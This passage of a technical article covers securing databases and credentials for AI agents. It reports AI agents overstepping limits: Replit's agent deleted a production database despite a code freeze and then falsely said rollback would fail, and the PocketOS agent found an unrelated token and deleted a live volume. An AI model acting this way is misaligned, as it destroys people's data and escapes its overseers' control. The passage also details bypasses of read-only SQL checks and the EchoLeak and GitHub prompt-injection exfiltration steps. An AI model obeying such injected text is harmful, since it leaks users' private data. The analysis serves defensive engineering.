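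Google offers a compromise in two of its PostgreSQL services, AlloyDB and Cloud SQL. With *parameterised secure views*, the model writes the SQL, and the application passes the user's ID to the database separately. In Google Cloud's example, an airline passenger asks where a bag is. The query can use only a view of the luggage table, and the view returns only that passenger's bags, however the model phrases the query. All passengers can share one database role, which has access to the view but not to the table behind it.

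This works only if the query cannot bypass the view or change the ID, so Google restricts what the query can do. Google Cloud's *Overview of parameterized secure views in Cloud SQL* lists some of the drawbacks. An administrator has to restart the database to turn the feature on, and a query fails if it reaches the view through a user-defined function.

On ordinary PostgreSQL, a developer can protect the setting with a signature. In EDB's design, a trusted part of the application stores the user's name, the time and a signature computed from a secret that the user's role cannot read. The policy calls a function that verifies the signature before accepting the name. An agent can still overwrite the setting, but it cannot forge a valid signature for Tom.

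It could still reuse a signed value of Tom's if it found one. EDB's sample code, only a proof of concept, records the time but never checks whether the value is too old. EDB also describes a version that stores each user's name in a protected table under a random session number that an agent could almost never guess. That version has to write to the database for each session, so it does not work on read-only copies.

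The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who writes the SQL | Source of the user's identity | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login, plain setting | model | a setting the model can change | the agent can pose as any user |
| Shared login, signed setting | model | a setting the model cannot forge | the developer must maintain security code |
| Separate logins | model | the database login | many roles and connections |
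| Parameterised secure views | model, within limits | a value the application passes separately | available only in certain services |
| Fixed queries | developer | a value the host fills in | answers only foreseen questions |

Separate logins are probably the best choice for agents that a company's own analysts use, since analysts need to run arbitrary SQL queries and are few enough that their logins are manageable. An agent that serves the public will usually be safer with fixed queries.

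### What Supabase changed

Supabase first tried to make the model less likely to follow instructions in the database. In July 2025, one of its engineers explained on Hacker News that the MCP server now wrapped query results in a warning not to follow any instructions they contained. Supabase had tested this with weaker models, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, and the engineer reported that the published attacks no longer worked. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or replied to its messages.

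The engineer called the warnings a mitigation and said prompt injection was a generally unsolved problem. Another commenter, tptacek, doubted that the approach could ever work and compared it to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript before running it with full trust. tptacek proposed having one model context read the tickets and another run the SQL, with ordinary code between them to enforce rules on what passes from one to the other.

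The objection seems right. Tests against published attacks show that those wordings fail, but an attacker can try others. The warning also doesn't change the permissions of `service_role`. By September, Supabase had concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough" and advised developers never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of real users. It also recognised that many people who build applications with AI have no separate test database and work on the live one.

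As of late 2026, Supabase still wraps query results in warnings, which it describes as "not foolproof". Its advice on live data is now less strict and allows a connection when a task requires evidence from production. The server can also ask the user to confirm SQL that it recognises as destructive, but if the user's application cannot display the confirmation form, the SQL runs without it. Confirmation would do little against the support-ticket attack, which copies tokens into a message without destroying anything.

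The larger change is in the tokens that developers create for the MCP server and other tools. Until August 2026, a personal access token could do anything its owner's account could do, in every project. On 10 August, Supabase (2026) began to offer tokens limited to particular projects and permissions. These did not work with the MCP server at first, so anyone who needed a token for an agent still had to create one with full access. They now work with it, and Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission that each MCP tool requires. The dashboard creates limited tokens by default. Developers who register their own OAuth application for the server have gained less, because they still have to grant it write access under every available scope.

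In September 2025 Supabase promised tokens with both tool-level and data-level permissions. The current permissions can restrict access by tool and by project, but not by table. A token that lets an agent run SQL on the support database can therefore keep it out of the company's other projects, but giving it access to `support_messages` and not `integration_tokens` still requires a narrow database role.

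Supabase also tells developers not to give the main MCP server to their customers, because it runs with the developer's permissions. For customers it has a separate server, which it describes as a way to connect an application's users through PostgREST. Requests through PostgREST run under the user's role, so the application's existing row-level policies apply.

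## Read-only modes in database tool servers

Many MCP servers for databases offer a read-only mode like the one that would have blocked the write in the Supabase demonstration. How well it works depends on what enforces it. In several servers, only a few lines of code enforced the mode, and a query could get around them.

This matters most when the server's database login could write anyway, which is common. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases and compared the access requested in their setup instructions with the operations in their source code. In 207 of them (81.5%), the instructions requested more access than the code used. Forty-seven requested root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of these contained only commands that read or insert rows. One recommended a superuser login for reading three tables of metadata. The 81.5% figure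 may be somewhat high, because a server that runs whatever SQL the model writes can need permissions that its own code doesn't show.

Ma and colleagues also ran a demonstration in which they gave a server meant only for analytics a login with administrative rights. The server produced a report normally, but text planted in the agent's context then led the agent to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command and logged it as an administrator's.

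### Three servers whose checks failed

ExecuteAutomation's database server had a tool called `read_query`, which rejected any query that did not begin with `SELECT`. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes two ways around this check (CVE-2025-59333). The server's PostgreSQL driver accepted several statements in one string, so an attacker could put a write after a harmless `SELECT`. A single `SELECT` can also do damage by calling a function, such as one a company may have written to update its data, or PostgreSQL's built-in function for ending another user's session. Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, used one permitted query to list what was running on the database and another to stop a long-running query. OSV lists every version up to 1.1.0 as affected and gives no fixed version. It advises users to restrict the server's permissions in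 the database itself.

Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL server, released in November 2024, relied on PostgreSQL to block writes. It ran each query in a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL blocks ordinary writes, and then rolled the transaction back. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows that the server's driver accepted several statements in one query. A query could therefore end the transaction and then write outside it, where the rollback could not undo the changes. In Datadog's example, someone asks a chatbot to run such a query, which deletes every table.

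To repair this, the server sends the query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one SQL statement in PostgreSQL, and closes the connection after each call. Closing the connection matters even if the server has a narrow database role. Datadog Security Labs found that a query could set a one-millisecond time limit on a shared connection, which made other users' longer queries on that connection fail.

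Distributing the fix took much longer than writing it. A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the server's release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, released the patch on 9 April. Anthropic fixed its source code and archived the project on 29 May, but left the flawed version on npm, the registry developers use to install such packages. In August, developers were still downloading the flawed version about 21,000 times a week.

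Xata, a database company, published a server with the same flaw and almost the same code. Node.js Security's *SQL Injection and Bypassing "Read-Only" Mode in Xata's MCP Server* reports that the maintainers responded by removing the server from their repository.

Later servers with more elaborate checks failed too. ProxySQL's read-only tool required each query to start with an approved word and rejected a list of dangerous phrases, but Sawicki found that a second statement renaming a table got through. Akamai, a cloud and security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found that the one for the Apache Doris database validated only the first part of each query. The server also added a database name from the caller to the front of the query without checking it, so an attacker could hide SQL there. Postgres MCP Pro parsed each query and allowed only approved functions, but it didn't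 check functions in the `FROM` clause. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* warns that an attacker could use such a function to read files on the database server.

### Four places to enforce the separation

A developer can check the text of a query, run it in a read-only transaction, run it under a role without write grants, or send it to a *read replica*, a copy of the database that continually receives changes from the original and accepts no other changes. The table shows what each method does on its own in PostgreSQL if the driver accepts several statements at once. The login has full write access in every column except the one for the narrow role.

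| What the agent sends | Text must begin with `SELECT` | Read-only transaction | Role without write grants | Read replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A `DELETE` | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| A `SELECT`, a command that ends the transaction, then a `DELETE` | runs | runs | blocked | blocked |
| A `SELECT` calling a function that deletes rows with the caller's rights | runs | blocked | blocked | blocked |
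| A `SELECT` calling a function that deletes rows with its owner's rights | runs | blocked | runs | blocked |
| A `SELECT` calling a function that ends another session | runs | runs | runs against sessions of the same role | runs against sessions on the replica |
| A `SELECT` on a table of secrets | runs | runs | depends on the role's read grants | runs |

The fourth row shows the main weakness of a narrow role. PostgreSQL lets a developer mark a function `SECURITY DEFINER`, which makes it run with the permissions of the role that owns it. Such a function can give people one controlled operation on a table they can't otherwise change. But every role can execute a new function by default until an administrator revokes that right, so a narrow role may be able to call functions that its administrator has forgotten about. *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* observes that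 even a server that parses queries properly can miss such a function, because the query contains only the function's name.

Read-only transactions leave a different gap because they still allow some writes to disk, according to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*. The mode blocks inserts, updates, deletions and changes to a table's structure, with an exception for temporary tables. It also blocks copying data into a permanent table, but not copying data out, and one form of copying out sends the data to a program on the database server. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reports that AWS's PostgreSQL server for MCP failed to block this command in its default read-only mode. An attacker could use it to run operating-system commands if the server's database role was a superuser or had the specific right to start programs. PostgreSQL's developers have disagreed about what the mode should guarantee. In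 the mailing-list thread *Re: our checks for read-only queries are not great*, one of them regretted that they had not settled what users should expect from it.

Some developers still overestimate the protection that read-only mode provides. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into SQL and uses the database driver to make the connection read-only, which the paper calls "a hard boundary". The driver does this by opening each transaction as read-only, so it provides no more protection than the reference server unless the system also limits each query to one statement.

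AWS had fixed another flaw in the same release, an incomplete list of forbidden SQL. In both notices, it calls a dedicated database role with minimal privileges "the strongest control". For read access, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) recommends a role that can connect to the database, use the necessary schemas (groups of tables) and select from them, with read-only transactions as its default. A query can change that default, so the protection comes mainly from not granting the role write permissions.

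A replica blocks every write listed in the table to the data it holds, even from a superuser, and PostgreSQL refuses to switch a session on it back to read-write mode. However, a replica costs money to run, its data can lag slightly behind the original, and a function that connects to another database could still write there. The best arrangement is probably a narrow role on a replica, with one statement per query and a fresh session for each call. The replica then blocks writes to its data by functions the administrator overlooked, and the role limits what the agent can read.

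#### Filtering by process

When several MCP servers share one database login, the database cannot identify which of them sent a query. Ma and colleagues built a filter for this case. It runs in the operating system, identifies the process behind each query, and blocks operations above the limit an administrator has set for that process. In tests with 123 working servers, it added 28 microseconds to the average query and cut median throughput by 13.6%. When they repeated the attack on the analytics server, the filter blocked the deletion.

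However, the filter classifies a query by its leading keyword, much as ExecuteAutomation's server did, so a write after a harmless `SELECT` or inside a function should get past it. The reported tests didn't cover these cases, since they varied only the operation, capitalisation and spacing. The prototype also lets through any message format it doesn't recognise. The PostgreSQL tests covered only the simple format, so the filter may not inspect prepared statements, which were the fix for the reference server. Ma and colleagues call a separate account with minimal privileges for each server "a strong baseline", and where a company can set up such accounts, the filter is better as an addition to them.

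### A reader and a writer

An agent that must also change data can work with two database identities. It always connects as the *reader*, which has no write grants. To make a change, the model requests a named operation, such as a refund, from a separate program that it doesn't control. That program checks the request, obtains a credential for the *writer*, and runs SQL that a developer wrote in advance. The credential lasts about a minute and never enters the agent's process.

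Suppose a customer paid €120 for order 5012 and asks for €40 back because one item arrived broken. Mia, who answers support messages, tells her agent to handle the request.

1. The agent reads the message and the order as `support_reader`.
2. The model requests `refund_order` with the order number, the amount and a reason from a fixed list. It can't specify who receives the money, because refunds always go to the card that paid.
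3. The refund service takes Mia's identity from her signed token and checks that she is handling this customer's ticket.
4. The service shows Mia the customer's name, the order and the amount. It takes the name and the order details from the database, not from the model's summary. Mia approves.
5. The service gets a one-minute credential for `refund_writer` and runs this:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO refunds (request_id, order_id, amount, approved_by)
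  VALUES ($1, $2, $3, $4);
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + $3 WHERE id = $2;
COMMIT;
```

The writer can insert refunds, read the columns these statements need, and update only the `refunded` column. The database also requires each request ID to be unique, each amount to be positive, and `refunded` never to exceed the sum paid. If either statement breaks a rule, PostgreSQL undoes both.

A limit on total refunds is safer in the database than in the service's code, because two requests can arrive together. If Mia and Tom each approve €80 for the same €120 order at the same moment, checks in the code may both find no earlier refund, and the customer gets €160. With the rule in the database, the second update waits for the first and then fails. Language models also write code that leaves this gap between check and write. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) reports a test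 in which Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra wrote SQL for changes governed by six such rules. In 15 of 60 trials, the SQL checked the rules first and then wrote the data.

After the €40 refund, the following could happen if the agent misreads its task or the customer's message contains injected instructions:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent sends SQL that sets `refunded` itself | the database refuses, because the reader cannot write |
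| The service repeats the approved request after a network error | the database refuses the duplicate request ID |
| The model requests €100 more on order 5012 | the database refuses, because the total would be €140 |
| The model requests a refund on another customer's order | the service refuses, because Mia isn't handling that ticket |
| The model requests €80 more on order 5012 | goes through if Mia approves |

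Only Mia can stop the last request, because €80 is within every limit. If she doesn't, an attacker gains at most the rest of what the customer paid, and the money goes to the card used for the payment. The writer can refund any order, and the model chose the order number, so a service that skipped the third step would make the same mistake with its own authority as Hardy's compiler.

PlanetScale's MCP server implements part of this design. It has separate tools for read and write queries. It creates a new database credential for each query and deletes it immediately afterwards. Read queries go to a replica by default if there is one. In PostgreSQL, they run under a role that can read every table but is subject to row-level security. If such a query returns no rows, the server warns that a policy may be hiding some, which addresses the silent omissions described earlier. An organisation's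 administrators can forbid write queries, but the default allows them, and a new restriction doesn't affect clients already authorised.

The write tool still accepts SQL from the model. PlanetScale blocks updates and deletions without a `WHERE` clause, but a clause that matches every row would presumably satisfy that rule. The server prompts the model to request a person's confirmation for commands that change a table's structure. A misled model might skip this step or describe the change wrongly, whereas the refund service itself produces Mia's approval screen.

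Microsoft's SQL MCP Server (Microsoft, 2026) takes an approach closer to named operations. A developer lists the tables, views and stored procedures that the server offers, and the server shows the agent only those that the current role may use. This helps only if the developer chooses the permissions carefully. The quick-start example lets anonymous users perform every operation on a table of customers.

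Like the fixed queries described earlier, named operations cover only what developers foresaw, a drawback that *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) also points out. This is a bigger problem for reading than for writing, because people ask unpredictable questions of a database, while a support department probably makes only a few kinds of change to an order and usually has rules for them already. With separate read and write identities, the agent can explore the data with its own SQL but change it only through named operations.

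### Replit's deletion of a production database

Replit is a platform where people build applications by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. After some queries returned no rows, the agent ran destructive commands anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, replied that it had panicked. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can generate a plausible explanation that is wrong. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data.

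Only the warnings protected the live data. SaaStr hadn't realised that the preview and live versions of the application shared a database, and the agent could write to it. Replit could have enforced the freeze on the data by withdrawing the agent's write access, regardless of how the model interpreted Lemkin's instructions.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on 20 July that the deletion "should never be possible". NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. That weekend, Replit began giving applications separate development and production databases. It also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans.

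Replit's current documentation describes a stricter separation. The agent can edit the development database but can only read production, through a replica. When the user publishes the application, Replit applies the development database's structural changes to production. Before doing so, it flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the application on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. As with the refund service, a person approves a change that the agent prepared but cannot carry out.

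An approved change can still destroy live data. If the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when prompted, publishing on Replit drops the column's data. Publishing also copies row-level security policies but not grants, and has limited support for roles, so a developer who tests an agent with a restricted role has to set up those restrictions again in production.

The separation covers only the databases that Replit manages. Some applications use an outside database, such as one at Supabase, and keep its connection string in Replit's secret store. If the agent can use that string to reach live data, it has the same kind of access it had at SaaStr. Users can also undo the separation for convenience. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, someone asked how to restore the old arrangement, and a reply suggested pointing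 the live application at the development database.

Backups are still necessary. Replit's *Data recovery* describes restoring a production database to an earlier point in time, with seven days of history on one of its paid plans. Database roles also do not protect against a hosting token that can delete the underlying storage, which is how PocketOS lost its data.

### Limits of separating reads from writes

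An agent with read-only access can still leak any data it can read if it has a way to send data out, as the calendar assistant with a mail tool did. Supabase wrote in 2025 that prompt injection remained its "number one concern" even in read-only mode.

Named operations can become such channels too. If the reason for a refund were free text that customers could see, an injected instruction could get the agent to fill it with another customer's address, so the refund service accepts only reasons from a list. But Mia's agent also has to answer the customer, and a fixed list can't cover its replies. The remaining protection is to keep data the agent doesn't need out of the reader's grants, so a support agent should not have a role that can read every table. Output limits help a little. *SQL Query Engine* returns at most 50 rows per query by default, mainly to save memory, but an agent can run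 more queries.

Some tasks also can't be split into unrestricted reads and predefined writes. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes an experiment with one such task, in which the agent learns that the database's disk is 95% full. The agent has to find out what is taking up the space before anyone can say what to delete, so a developer could hardly write the deletion in advance. Even exploring the database can require more access than a narrow role allows. Several of the experiment's least-privilege roles could not list the objects in the database, so the researchers added a tool that listed them under a broader identity and returned only names and counts.

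For jobs like these, the agent can work on a copy of the database and produce a list of proposed changes. After a person or a program reviews the list, the writer applies the changes to the original. Merging thousands of duplicate customer records would suit this method. The original may change during the review, so each update should go through only if the row still has the values the agent read. Otherwise the merge could overwrite an address that a customer corrected that morning.

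A replica causes a similar problem when the agent checks its own writes. Suppose Mia's agent looks up order 5012 just after the €40 refund, before the change has reached the replica. It finds no refund and requests €40 again. The second request has a new ID, and the €80 total is below the €120 paid, so the database will accept it if Mia approves. To avoid this, the agent can read from the original after a write, which PlanetScale's read tool allows, or the refund service can show Mia the earlier refund when it asks her to approve another.

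## The PocketOS deletion and the unrestricted token

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on Friday 24 April 2026 after an AI agent found a token for the company's hosting account. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Jer Crane, describes 23 April as the day before the deletion, though some reports give the wrong date.

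The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of a system where developers try out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume, which turned out to hold the production database. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

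Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. But Railway's API accepted the token for any action in the account.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

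When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation, like the one from Replit's agent, is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands", which doesn't strictly cover a request to a hosting company.

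### Three accounts of the failure

Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not work, but criticizes Railway more harshly. Railway's page for creating tokens did not warn that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes, and the API required no confirmation. Crane also writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so each was "effectively root".

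Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. The request carried a valid token, and the API "honored it" as it would a request from a deployment script. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace (an organisation's area on Railway) or a single environment of a project, but Crane's had the widest scope, the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make clear which kind to choose and that the easiest option gave too much access.

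So Crane was wrong about environments and resources but right about operations. The error matters less than it seems, because PocketOS presumably needed the token for its live service's domains. Even the narrowest suitable token would therefore have covered the production environment, including the production volume.

The API was also dangerous without an agent. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* that they had used the same operation to delete one of two conflicting volumes and had chosen the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to volumes that people deleted in the dashboard, Railway's website for managing projects.

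Other critics blamed PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* faults it for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames a decision to give an agent access to production. By Crane's account, though, the agent was working in staging, and nobody had decided to give it production access. It had that access because it could read a file containing a powerful token. PocketOS was responsible for leaving the token there and for having no usable backup less than three months old.

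### Recovery and reversible deletion

Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the recovery appeared complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups in case of disasters such as a data centre fire. The deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

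Railway then changed the API to match the dashboard. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, a volume deleted through the API can now be recovered for 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups.

Reversible deletion complements permissions because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting which deletions will be mistakes. Administrators sometimes need to delete volumes, and Railway can let their tokens do so while still giving them time to notice an error. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the ability to undo the deletion would probably have reduced three days of disruption to a short outage.

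The undo period has to be longer than the time people take to notice a deletion. A 48-hour period that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before a company that closes for the weekend would see that anything was missing. The credential that deletes data must also be unable to end the undo period early, or an agent trying to free the space could delete the data and then end the period.

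Railway's protection also has a gap for volumes that are wiped rather than deleted. Wiping erases a volume's contents but leaves the volume in place. In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In *Production Data Loss*, a forum thread started by muckenhammer-create (2026), a reply offered the 48-hour period for deleted volumes but not for wiped ones. Railway recommends separate database dumps to protect against the loss of a volume. These dumps are also needed when an agent deletes rows with SQL, because this leaves the volume in place. No undo feature can recall data that an agent has sent to a stranger.

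### Token restrictions by December 2026

Abdelwahab promised to look again at how Railway presents the different kinds of token. More than seven months later, Railway's *Public API* listed the same four:

| Credential | What it reaches | Limit on operations |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | everything the user can reach | the user's own role |
| Workspace token | one workspace | none listed |
| Project token | one environment in one project | none listed |
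| OAuth token | workspaces or projects the user selects | viewer, member or admin level |

None of these can be restricted to domains. The three OAuth levels correspond to roles, and Railway's *Workspaces* shows that only administrators may delete volumes. A member-level OAuth token should therefore be unable to delete a volume, even if an administrator authorised the token.

Some evidence suggests that Railway enforces these levels. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337 could create services through the API but not delete them, despite being an administrator. A Railway employee explained that the program must be using an OAuth token without an admin scope. The employee suggested creating a personal API token, the same kind that the PocketOS agent found, because these tokens "bypass that check entirely".

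In August, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token, so that an agent could not damage production. The accepted answer was that Railway had none, and that dimau should instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. The same kind of safeguard had failed at PocketOS. OAuth's viewer level comes close to what dimau wanted, but a developer has to register an OAuth application to use it.

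Railway has made more progress on managing people and finding old tokens. Companies on some plans can now limit which projects each employee may open, but Railway's *Access groups* warns that workspace tokens ignore these limits and advises administrators to treat such a token as equivalent to admin access. Since November, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026), administrators can see and revoke every workspace token. Previously, only the person who created a token could see or revoke it. Cooper and colleagues report that Railway also invalidated every user session and token after its October breach, which should have disabled any forgotten tokens.

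#### The MCP server

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server as a safer way to connect agents. Railway's *Changelog #0286* (2026) had announced the server a week before the deletion. A client connects through OAuth, the user chooses which workspaces and projects it may reach, and the access token expires after an hour. Abdelwahab adds that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the tools are predefined.

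This is too strong, because the agent at PocketOS called the API directly, and a safer server would not have helped while the agent could still read the old token. Some of the server's predefined tools can also do harm. In May the server had seven tools, one of which passed requests in ordinary language to Railway's own agent, which had many more. By December the server had about 60, including one that deletes backups. Railway marks destructive tools so that clients can ask the user for confirmation, but whether they ask depends on the client.

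A coding agent on a developer's computer now connects to the server by default through Railway's command-line program, using the developer's login session. This avoids storing a long-lived token in the editor's settings, but the developer no longer chooses projects on a consent screen unless they select OAuth.

Neither connection lets a developer grant access to staging alone. OAuth consent covers whole projects, which can contain both staging and production. Project tokens cover a single environment, but the server rejects them because it requires a user's identity for billing and audit records. To connect as a named user with access only to staging, a developer would have to put staging in its own project or pay for the Enterprise feature that restricts production to administrators.

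### What would have stopped the deletion

The table applies five measures to the deletion, one at a time.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Delegated identity, with Crane as the user | none, because Crane's account could delete the volume |
| Domains-only scope | Railway refuses the request |
| One-hour token lifetime | Railway refuses the request, unless someone created the token within the past hour |
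| Separate production credentials | the agent cannot reach production, if it can find only the staging ones |
| Reversible deletion | the database goes offline, but Crane can restore it |

Delegated identity would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent did not exceed its user's permissions. Railway's *Feedback*, a forum page from before the deletion, confirms that ordinary members already could not delete volumes, so Crane must have been an administrator, as founders usually are. A token that named both Crane and the agent would have made the logs clearer without changing the outcome.

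The agent could have had its own Railway account with the member role at no extra charge. That role would have prevented it from deleting volumes, even when working for an administrator. But a member can still read and change a project's variables, which often include the database password, and an agent with that password can delete the tables.

A domains-only scope would have suited this incident best. Even if Crane had left the token in the same file for years, the worst an agent could have done with it was break the company's web addresses. But Railway did not offer such a scope.

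A one-hour token lifetime would probably have prevented the deletion, even though an hour is hundreds of times longer than the agent needed. The agent used a token left over from an earlier job, not one that its host kept renewing, and expiry disables such leftover tokens. Expiry doesn't help if the file also contains a refresh token, or if the developer is logged in on the same computer, because the agent can then obtain new access.

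Separate credentials for staging and production help only if they are also stored separately. If PocketOS had given the agent a token limited to staging but left Crane's token where it was, the agent could have made the same request. The Enterprise restriction on production would not have helped either, because it doesn't apply to administrators.

### Every credential within reach

The formula given earlier for an agent's authority, *E* = *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *P*, describes one token. An agent that can read files and run commands may have access to many. If *C* is the set of credentials it can reach, its real authority is the union of what each one permits:

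*E*(*C*) = ⋃ (*U*ᵢ ∩ *S*ᵢ ∩ *P*ᵢ), for every credential *i* in *C*.

An agent's access is the union of what its credentials allow, so it is at least as wide as the broadest credential. At PocketOS, the agent may have had only modest permissions for its work in staging, but Crane's token gave it access to the whole account, and narrowing the staging permissions further would not have reduced that access. The set *C* can also grow during a task, because an agent with a token that can read a project's variables may find a database password there and use it to reach the data.

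Narrow permissions may even lead an agent to look for broader ones. The PocketOS agent started looking after a credential problem blocked its work. A person who is denied access might ask a colleague for help, but an agent told to finish the job may try to get around the denial. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to remove other credentials from the agent's reach before narrowing its own token's permissions.

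#### Isolating files and environment

The usual method is to run the agent in a container or virtual machine that contains only the files for the task. The developer's home directory should stay outside, because command-line programs tend to store login sessions there, as Railway's does. SSH keys, password managers and browsers with logged-in accounts should also stay outside.

A program normally inherits the environment variables of the program that started it, so an agent launched from a developer's terminal receives every key the developer has loaded there. It is safer to start the agent with an empty environment and add only the variables it needs. On a cloud server, the developer should also block the agent's access to the internal address where programs can request the server's credentials.

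None of this helps if the secret is in the project folder, which the agent has to read. Abdelwahab says only that the token was on the user's machine. If the file containing it was part of PocketOS's code, a container with that code would have included the token too. Developers can scan the folder for secrets and move them to a store that the agent cannot open. They should also revoke any they find, because deleting a secret from a file does not remove it from the project's version history. Some ordinary habits put secrets back in the folder. For example, Railway's MCP documentation includes a sample prompt for having an agent fetch a project's variables and save them in a `.env` file.

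Running an agent on a separate machine doesn't give it separate permissions either. Railway's *Cloud agents* describes virtual machines where coding agents can work while the developer's laptop is closed, but each agent "runs signed in as you". This protects the files on the laptop, but the agent still has the developer's access to Railway.

Restricting the network adds a second barrier. If the agent's container had been unable to connect to Railway, the agent could not have used the stolen token. Blocking access is harder when the agent's job includes deploying to Railway, because the API accepts every operation at the same address, so a firewall that allows the agent to list projects also allows it to delete a volume. An intermediary has to read the body of each request to tell the two apart, and it can also hold the credential, as described earlier.

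Before giving an agent real work, a developer can open a terminal inside its container and look for credentials. The developer should check what the service permits with each one, rather than rely on its name or intended purpose. An agent isolated in this way will sometimes get stuck and have to ask for help. In PocketOS's staging environment, the agent would have messaged Crane about a credential mismatch.

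## Leaks within the user's own permissions in Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub

An agent that can't reach stray credentials can still leak whatever its own token lets it read. In 2025, security researchers showed this with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mail and files, and with an agent connected to GitHub. Both agents stayed within their users' permissions.

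### EchoLeak

For each question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, documents, internal websites and Teams chats, and gives the model whatever looks relevant. Aim Labs, then the research team of the company Aim Security, found that an outsider could exploit this with a single email, and named the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Against Ana, it would have gone like this:

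1. The attacker sends Ana a long email with sections on common office topics, such as leave and onboarding. When she later asks Copilot about one of these, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
2. The email asks for the most sensitive information available and for an image whose web address contains it. The text reads as if the attacker had written it for Ana and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions misses it.
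3. Copilot puts the image in its answer. Microsoft strips outside links from answers, but its filter doesn't recognise one way of writing them.
4. Ana's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the information in it, out of the company. Microsoft allowed the page to load images only from approved domains, but a Teams service on one of those domains would fetch any address it received.

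Ana would have seen at most a broken image. A single answer could leak only the conversation so far and the retrieved material in the model's context.

According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Ravia knew of no affected customers, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data.

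### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes a similar leak through GitHub's own MCP server. The researchers set up a test user with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent.

The test user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions to access the private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. The pull request exposed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. All of this was demonstration data.

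Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A user who read the confirmation for the pull request might have noticed the salary in it, if the screen showed the full text.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private repositories because the MCP server works through the user's account. The attack didn't use a bug in the server, so Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't fix the problem by patching the server alone.

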